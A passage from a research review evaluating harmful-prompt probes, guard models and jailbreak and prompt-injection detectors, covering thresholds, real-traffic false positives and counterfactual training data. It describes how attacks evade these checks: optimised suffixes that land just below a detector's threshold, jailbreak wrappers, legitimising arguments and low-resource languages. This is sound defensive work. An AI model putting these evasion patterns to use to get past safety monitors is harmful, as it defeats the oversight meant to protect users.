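The 38 probes fell into two groups. Those with a Π of at most 0.18 caught at most 3 percentage points more harmful prompts than the assistant's refusals did, while those with a Π of at least 0.25 caught 4 to 10 points more. The better probes were therefore mostly detecting that the assistant was about to refuse or had come close to refusing. Part of their lead came from refusals that phrase matching had counted as answers, so the lead would probably shrink with better labels.

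Further training on harm labels did not produce a probe that was both independent and better. A linear probe reading just before the reply beat the assistant by 8 points with 100 examples per class, but trailed it by 2.5 points with 2,000. Its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12 over the same range.

The prompts contain more information than these probes used. Jev, a commercial model that reads a prompt alongside a written definition of harm, did better than both the probes and the assistants. A better score is therefore possible, though it requires a call to another model for each prompt.

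### Offset and overlap in the same data

The false-alarm rule already gives each probe the best global threshold its false-alarm limit allows, so moving that threshold can't recover the remaining misses without exceeding the limit. Those misses must come from score offsets between kinds of prompt or from overlap between harmful and benign scores within a kind, and there is evidence of both.

The results on jailbreak prompts point to overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests. Both kinds of request had the same kind of wrapping, so a classifier could not use the wrapping to tell them apart. At its published threshold, Latent Guard passed 80% of the harmful prompts and flagged 3% of the harmless ones when it monitored Qwen3-32B. On Gemma-3-12B, it passed 11% of the harmful prompts and flagged 79% of the harmless ones. Correcting the thresholds would help little, even though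 the errors are in opposite directions. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the harmful and harmless means are about 1.0 standard deviations apart on Qwen and 0.4 on Gemma. With thresholds that pass 95% of harmless prompts, Latent Guard would then catch about 27% of the harmful prompts on Qwen and 11% on Gemma. Llama Guard 3 would catch about half.

The linear probe gave much higher scores to harmless jailbreak-style prompts than to benign prompts with alarming words. When the researchers applied the false-alarm limit only to the benign prompts with alarming words, the probe beat the assistant's refusals by 47 points, which implies a catch rate of roughly 79%. But the same threshold flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

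Separate thresholds might therefore help this probe a lot. If a system used the lower threshold for every prompt without a jailbreak wrapper, it would catch about 60% of the harmful prompts even if it missed all 300 harmful jailbreaks, compared with 32% under one threshold. But more than half of the harmful prompts without a jailbreak wrapper contained a legitimising argument, and the test set has no harmless requests with such arguments. If harmless requests of this kind also score high, the system would refuse many of them at the lower threshold, and most of the gain would disappear.

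The same gap affects a result for Llama Guard 3. Of the harmful requests it flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when they included the legitimising argument. Its ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones hardly changed, so Mishra and colleagues conclude that the threshold is at fault. However, they compared the reworded harmful requests with harmless requests in ordinary wording. A legitimising argument may lower the scores of harmless requests just as much, in which case the problem is an offset, or leave them unchanged, in which case the problem is overlap.

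### Harm that a model detects but doesn't refuse

Comparing languages is cleaner, because the same prompts exist in each one. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three assistants in 23 languages in June 2026. The assistants refused 88% of harmful prompts in ten languages common on the web, but only 44% in six that are rare there: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They still answered about 90% of the harmless prompts in those six.

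The researchers built a direction from prompts in the ten common languages, using the same method as Schwarz's probe. Scores along this direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the rare languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases. But harmful prompts scored lower in the rare languages than in the common ones, and this offset directly affected refusals. Adding the direction to the activations made the assistants refuse more often, and prompts in rare languages needed a larger addition.

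The evidence that the assistants recognise harm is weaker than the AUROC suggests. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, so a direction that detected only alarming topics would also score well on this test. In addition, Google Translate produced most of the translations.

Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier from ten related directions. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the assistant's activations; otherwise, it removes the direction. The table shows the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six rare languages.

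| Assistant | Unmodified | Classifier fitted to common languages | With 32 examples per class from the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Fitting the classifier to each language helped Llama by 22.5 points and the others by about 4. This resembles the gain from separate thresholds, but it isn't the same measurement because the new examples also changed the classifier's weights and the researchers did not hold the benign pass rate fixed.

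They also measured how far each prompt's score was from the threshold, regardless of which side it was on. The first four columns below give the average distance. The scales differ between assistants, so these distances can only be compared within a row. The last column is for the harmful prompts that were still not refused, and gives the share of them that the classifier had already labelled harmful.

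| Assistant | Harmful, newly refused | Harmful, still not refused | Harmless, newly refused | Harmless, still answered | Failures already labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.342 | 0.526 | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.551 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 1.120 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.703 | 50.3% |

For Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier labelled harmless. Aziz and colleagues say that calibrating the threshold would address most of them. This seems too optimistic, because they counted these failures after calibrating the classifier for each language. The harmless prompts it wrongly flagged also lay close to the threshold, so a lower threshold would probably cause more false positives. This suggests that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap somewhat.

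In about two thirds of Qwen's failures, the classifier labelled the prompt harmful and the system added the direction, but the assistant still didn't refuse. Neither a new threshold nor a better score would fix this. A guard that refused flagged prompts directly, instead of steering the assistant, would refuse about 85% of the harmful prompts for Qwen, compared with 63% for the steered assistant. For Llama, it would refuse 68% instead of 48%. The published breakdown covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones such a guard would also refuse.

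The language model that judged the replies had instructions to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal, so some of these failures may be replies that gave no harmful help.

### A category that needs a better score

The overlap is clearer in requests that combine an image with text. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies two assistants that send each piece of input to a few of their many internal sub-networks. The paper's probe reads the scores that determine which sub-networks are used.

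Some unsafe requests pair a harmless image with a harmless question that together ask for something dangerous. The assistant Qwen3-VL failed on 50.5% of these, while the probe missed 2.0%. The probe refused more benign requests (5.5% compared with 3.0%), but that difference is far too small to explain the improvement.

Requests with a harmful image and a harmless question were harder to separate from benign ones. The probe missed 14.5% of them, and when the researchers varied its threshold, it caught more only by refusing noticeably more benign requests. The other three kinds of unsafe request stayed fairly easy to separate over a range of thresholds. The difficulty with harmful images is therefore mostly that their scores overlap with those of benign requests. When the researchers left this kind of request out of the probe's training, it missed 83.4% of them.

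This probe clearly beat the assistant's own behaviour, unlike the independent probes that Mishra and colleagues tested. This is most likely because its training and test requests came from the same benchmark. Yang and colleagues also tested it on two other benchmarks, where it caught every harmful request, but they included no benign requests, so its false-positive rate there is unknown.

### False positives with nearly the same score

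Sometimes false positives have such similar scores that moving the threshold seems useless. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, describe such a case in CASCADE, their own detector for malicious instructions hidden in text that an assistant reads. CASCADE requires choosing a threshold, just as a refusal classifier does.

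The full system wrongly flagged 143 benign texts that a simpler, rules-only version had passed. The middle half of these texts scored between 0.4536 and 0.5244 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that no threshold on this score would remove the false positives without losing a comparable number of true detections.

A narrow range of scores among the false positives doesn't by itself prove that the score is wrong. If nearly all malicious texts scored above 0.6, a threshold of 0.55 would remove most of the false positives and still catch nearly all the malicious texts. The score is at fault only if many malicious texts fall in the same range, and the paper doesn't report how many do. CASCADE also combines this score with the output of its rules before deciding, and it did not record the combined score.

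Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of the 143 apparent false positives, chosen at random. Four were short, ordinary questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe, and three of those scored 0.51 or 0.52. The detector may give short questions a high score. If malicious short questions score higher still, a separate threshold for short questions would solve the problem, but if they also score about 0.5, the score has to change. Another of the eight asked for software to hijack a vehicle's controls and had been wrongly labeled benign.

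### Missing measurements on matched pairs

None of these four studies reports the decomposition test on contrastive pairs. The closest result is one by Schwarz, which Mishra and colleagues cite. On harmful and benign requests about the same topic, the AUROC of probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69. Offsets between topics could lower AUROC in this way, but they would have to be very large. If offsets are normally distributed with standard deviation σ,

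AUROC = Φ(*d* / √(2(1 + σ²))).

With a separation of 3, σ would have to be about 4 to give an AUROC of 0.69. The difference between easy and hard chemistry questions in Anthropic's tests was only about 1.5, so overlap probably explains most of Schwarz's result. Measuring the catch rate with a separate threshold for each topic would confirm or rule this out.

Each study needs a different addition to its test set. The study of 15 assistants needs harmless requests that use the same legitimising arguments as the harmful ones. The study of rare languages needs pairs of benign and harmful prompts on the same topic, ideally written or checked by native speakers, and should report the classifier's false-positive rate in each language. The study of requests with images needs the same image with a benign and a harmful question, and the same question with a benign and a harmful image. CASCADE needs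 malicious and benign short questions, and should report the combined score that decides each case.

In every study, the researchers would also have to publish each pair's topic and both of its scores. They could then fit thresholds on half of the pairs and measure the catch rate on the other half, once with a global threshold and once with a threshold for each topic.

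## Do results from curated prompts hold on real traffic?

All three remedies depend on prompts that someone has selected or written: benign prompts to set thresholds, pairs to train on, and exemplars to consult at decision time. A remedy that worked in testing may fail in use if users send different prompts. Researchers have tested this most directly for thresholds.

### Curated thresholds on real users' prompts

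Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors of jailbreak attempts on four older chat assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All four detectors read the assistant's internal state as well as receiving the text:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored reference prompts, half of them benign and half malicious.
- GradSafe works out how the assistant's parameters would change if it learned to comply with the prompt, and compares this gradient with the gradients of known unsafe prompts.
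- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- A linear probe learns to separate the activations of MTK's benign and malicious reference prompts.

The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users. The table shows the share that each detector flagged.

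| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

The results on WildChat were similar. The thresholds exceeded 5% there in 19 of 20 cases, counting a fifth detector that only measures how unusual the text is. Removing conversations with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

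A calibration set of 200 prompts is small, so some error is due to chance. But chance would rarely push the false-positive rate above about 9%, and 12 of the 16 rates in the table are higher than that. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, MTK flagged fewer ToxicChat prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold. The rates are too high because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts. A larger Dolly sample would reduce the chance error but would not correct this difference.

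Part of the gap may arise because MTK and the linear probe use other Dolly prompts as benign references, which new Dolly prompts probably resemble especially closely. This can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe doesn't use Dolly as a reference and had the highest rate in the table.

Setting MTK's threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought its false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either. But with the ToxicChat threshold, MTK's average catch rate over twelve kinds of attack fell from 97% to 57% on Llama-2 and from 93% to 74% on Llama-3, because much of its apparent success had come from flagging too many prompts.

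### Attacks just below the threshold

Results also vary widely between kinds of attack, which the average doesn't show. One kind adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. MTK's AUROC for this attack on Llama-2 was 0.942. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, that would imply a catch rate of about 72% at a 5% false-positive rate, but the actual catch rate was 11.4%. The attacks' scores were tightly clustered just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly would have caught all of them while raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%.

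The added string itself evidently lowers the score. MTK caught 94% of 850 different harmful requests on Llama-2 and 97% on Llama-3. When Tehabsim and colleagues attached such strings to the same requests, it caught 11% on Llama-2 and under 1% on Llama-3.

The other detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and assistant, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85 or more on at least one common kind of attack but caught less than 20% of those attacks. With a stricter limit of 1% false positives, no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

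These figures are for attacks that anyone can copy from published work. Attackers familiar with the detector could probably do better. The benign prompts are unrelated to the attacks, so the study doesn't show how well the detectors handle contrastive pairs.

### Changing the reference examples

The second experiment in *Beyond AUROC* tests how much MTK depends on its stored examples. At each layer of the assistant, MTK ranks the stored prompts by how close they are to the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the *k* nearest benign ones:

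*r* = (*k* + 1)/2 + (1/*k*) Σⱼ *m*ⱼ.

Here *m*ⱼ is the number of malicious examples closer than the *j*-th nearest benign example. Suppose *k* is 3 and the six closest examples are, in order, benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious and benign. The benign ones rank first, third and sixth, so *r* = 10/3, or about 3.3. If the three closest examples were all benign, *r* would be 2.

MTK flags a prompt when its pattern of ranks across the layers is unusual for a benign prompt. It therefore detects prompts that are unusual relative to the stored examples, and these prompts may or may not be malicious. On three of the four assistants, prompts with the optimised string had fewer malicious examples nearby than benign prompts did.

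When the researchers redrew the stored examples at random and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's catch rate for this attack on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They then replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with examples of the attack that were not in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with more examples of the ordinary kind. They reset the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate each time and averaged the results over three sets of examples.

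| Assistant | This attack caught: control | This attack caught: attack examples | Other eleven kinds caught: control | Other eleven kinds caught: attack examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 36% | 32% | 42% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, adding the new examples fixed the gap but lowered the catch rate for other attacks by 6 to 7 percentage points. Llama-2 improved without this loss. On Mistral, the new examples did not improve detection of the attack they targeted, and they reduced the catch rate for the others by more than three quarters. A developer who tested only the newly added attack would have missed the drop in detection of the others.

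Other systems that consult stored examples, such as Membrane, could have the same problem. In Membrane, a language model reads the examples and makes the decision, so the size of the effect may be quite different. Its developers would have to test each change to the memory on every kind of attack and on benign traffic.

Small faults in the stored examples can also affect results. Three badly formatted prompts in MTK's source data often ranked close to the attack on Llama-2. Over 50 random draws, the AUROC for the attack tended to be higher when more of these prompts were included (rank correlation 0.83). MTK's published configuration had the highest average AUROC of all the runs on three assistants and the second highest on Llama-2, so a developer who drew new examples should expect somewhat worse results.

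### Conversations and images

Two other studies found even larger errors when thresholds moved to new data, but neither tests single text prompts, as *Beyond AUROC* does.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) used GradSafe to judge whole conversations. The main version of their detector scores each run of up to three consecutive user messages and assigns the highest score to the conversation. They chose the threshold with the best F1 on 537 human-written jailbreak conversations and 183 benign ones generated by a language model. At that threshold, the detector flagged 8.74% of the synthetic benign conversations but 90.85% of 2,000 benign conversations from WildChat.

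The WildChat conversations were longer, and every extra message adds another chance of a false alarm, but length explains only part of the jump. Most synthetic conversations had two user messages, so 8.74% corresponds to a risk of about 4.5% per message. If these risks were independent, a conversation would need more than 50 messages to reach 91%, so the content must also matter a great deal. The synthetic conversations covered topics such as cooking and travel, while the real ones included role-play, technical instructions and emotionally intense discussion. Some real conversations also contained jailbreak templates, so a few of the apparent false positives may have been correct.

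Resetting the threshold would fix the false positives, but the detector would still miss many attacks. Its F1 on the synthetic benchmark implies that it caught about 98% of the attacks there. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations, it caught only 40% of attacks. Scoring each message separately raised this to 51%.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, tested probes at four layers of two assistants on requests that combine an image with text. They set thresholds to flag 5% of benign requests on one benchmark, then applied them to another, though neither benchmark is real traffic. Thresholds set on VSCBench flagged between 1.7% and 13.6% of benign requests on MSSBench, and those set on MSSBench flagged between 55.0% and 79.5% on VSCBench.

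New thresholds necessarily brought all the false-positive rates close to 5%, because the researchers set and tested them on the same benign requests. The probes then caught only 6% to 14% of harmful requests, and no more than 15% even when the thresholds were chosen using the correct labels. Probes trained on the target benchmark caught 30% to 41% of harmful requests with unfamiliar images, so most of the loss came from the transferred probes' scores rather than the thresholds. The likely reason is that these probes read only the image, so they had learned which kinds of picture one benchmark labelled dangerous.

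Text can provide a similar shortcut. Zhang and colleagues assembled 198 pairs with the same photograph and opposite requests. A probe given a blank grey image instead of the photograph still had an AUROC of 0.96. It did equally well on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 alarming terms, so the phrasing must have revealed the label.

The researchers then built groups of four image-text combinations by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene with each of two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act on it. Only the request to act on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A classifier that uses just the image or just the text can pick out the unsafe combination in at most half of the groups, but probes that used both did so in 93% to 96%. This is good evidence that the assistants' activations contain the relevant information, though the probes were trained on groups of the same kind.

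### Does training on pairs generalise?

A classifier trained on edited examples may likewise do well only on other edited examples. In the film-review study, training on edited reviews greatly improved accuracy on other edited reviews, but workers had followed the same instructions in editing both sets. Later language-processing studies tested such classifiers on unedited data, with mixed results.

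Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained the language model RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used 8,300 examples, of which 1,700 were originals and the rest were edited versions. On sentences from other sources, the model did better than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than when trained on 8,300 unedited examples.

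One reason is that edits reuse most of the original wording, so the edited set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set. The edits may also have strengthened an existing bias. Models trained on the edited set did worse than models trained on the originals alone when tested on sentences with an irrelevant negation added.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* offers a more general explanation, that edits cover only some of the features that determine the label. Suppose a prompt can be harmful because of the action it requests or the target of that action, but every training pair changes only the action. The target is the same in both prompts of each pair, so it can't help the classifier tell them apart. In the paper's linear model, the classifier ignores the unedited feature entirely, just as it ignores a misleading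 word that appears in both prompts. If the edited features carry too little of the useful information, training with the edits gives worse results than training without them.

The paper's experiments showed the same pattern. After training on edits that insert words, RoBERTa was 79% accurate on other insertions. It was 55% accurate on edits that add or remove a negation, compared with 69% after training on ordinary examples. Training on more kinds of edits improved accuracy on outside data, even with the same number of examples. But training on the dataset's full range of edits beat training on ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples.

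Studies of hateful and sexist posts are closer to refusal. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, replaced part of a training set with edited posts, keeping its size about the same. They tested the classifiers on posts that mention women or minority groups, some harmful and some not. The table shows BERT's results and the separation *d* those results imply if scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

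| Test posts | Training | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed | Implied *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, social media | Originals | 36% | 44% | 0.5 |
| | With edits | 43% | 24% | 0.9 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Originals | 24% | 35% | 1.1 |
| | With edits | 8% | 13% | 2.5 |
| Sexism, social media | Originals | 16% | 64% | 0.6 |
| | With edits | 37% | 33% | 0.8 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Originals | 32% | 57% | 0.3 |
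| | With edits | 49% | 41% | 0.3 |

For hate speech, the edits clearly improved the score, especially on HateCheck, a set of short, purpose-written test cases. For sexism, the edits had mostly the same effect as lowering the threshold. The researchers think that many edits made a post harmless by changing the gendered word, which taught the classifier to treat that word as a sign of sexism. A refusal classifier could similarly learn to treat alarming words as signs of harm if the benign prompts in its pairs left them out. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by keeping those words in the benign prompts wherever possible.

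Another risk is that edits written by a language model may not change the label as intended. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with those from three automatic systems. Human edits helped most on outside data, and ChatGPT's came a close second. Edits from the two weaker systems did poorly and often changed too little to alter the label. For example, one system turned "female engineering teachers" into "female managers teachers" in a sexist sentence, which remained sexist. Today's models surely make fewer such mistakes, but a developer still has to check the labels.

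Larger edits may improve coverage. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that freer rewriting worked better than minimal edits when classifiers judged reviews from unfamiliar sources. The effect also varies by task and language. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), training on edited examples generally improved results on human-written edits in one dataset. In another dataset, it made results worse in English but better in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili when the edits covered several languages.

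These studies mostly used small models, so their numbers may not apply to current guard models. But their explanation fits the result from the political pairs, which greatly reduced refusals of benign political prompts but did not improve results on XSTest. Training on pairs seems to help with the distinctions the pairs cover, and a developer would need to test whether it helps with any others.

### What a sound evaluation reports

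Real traffic contains no matched pairs and usually few harmful prompts, while curated pairs don't show how often ordinary users would face a refusal. A developer therefore needs to test the classifier on both, and should use the same threshold or set of thresholds for each. If the developer tunes the threshold on pairs and then raises it for real users, the published catch rate no longer applies, as MTK's drop from 97% to 57% shows.

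With the thresholds fixed, the evaluation should report:

- the pair-correct rate, on pairs that the developer used neither for training nor for calibration
- the benign pass rate for each topic, with the number of prompts behind it
- the realised false-positive rate on real traffic that the developer held out from calibration.

Each figure needs an interval. If a system gets 170 of 200 pairs right, its pair-correct rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 89%. Pairs that share a prompt, as some in XSTest do, aren't independent, and neither are prompts from the same user, so the calculation has to treat each such set as one group. For jailbreaks, Tehabsim and colleagues also recommend reporting the catch rate for each kind of attack, and repeating the test with different reference examples if the detector uses them.

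The interval around a false-positive rate should be compared with the target rate. On Llama-3, MTK flagged 58 of 500 ToxicChat prompts, a rate of 11.6% with an interval of about 9% to 15%. This was the lowest of MTK's four rates, and it was still clearly above the 5% target. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) divides the realised rate by the target, so a ratio of 1 is on target. MTK's ratio here is 2.3, with an interval of 1.8 to 2.9.

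Labelling real traffic takes less work than it might seem. Let *F* be the share of all prompts that the system flags, π the share that are harmful and *C* the catch rate. The false-positive rate is then

(*F* − π*C*)/(1 − π).

If the system flags 5% of traffic and 1% of traffic is harmful, the false-positive rate must be between 4.0% and 5.1%, no matter how many of the harmful prompts it catches. For a closer estimate, people need to read only the flagged prompts, or 250 out of 5,000. They would still have to read some of the unflagged prompts to estimate how many harmful ones the system missed.

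An interval accounts for sampling error, but not for later changes in traffic or in the assistant. A company can monitor the scores for signs of these changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested such a monitor in 800 trials with altered prompts. The monitor raised an alarm in every trial, but it stayed silent on a matching stream of unaltered prompts in only 694 (86.8%, with an interval of 84.2% to 88.9%). An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but not whether the system now refuses too much or too little. To find that out, the company has to label new prompts and measure the rates again.
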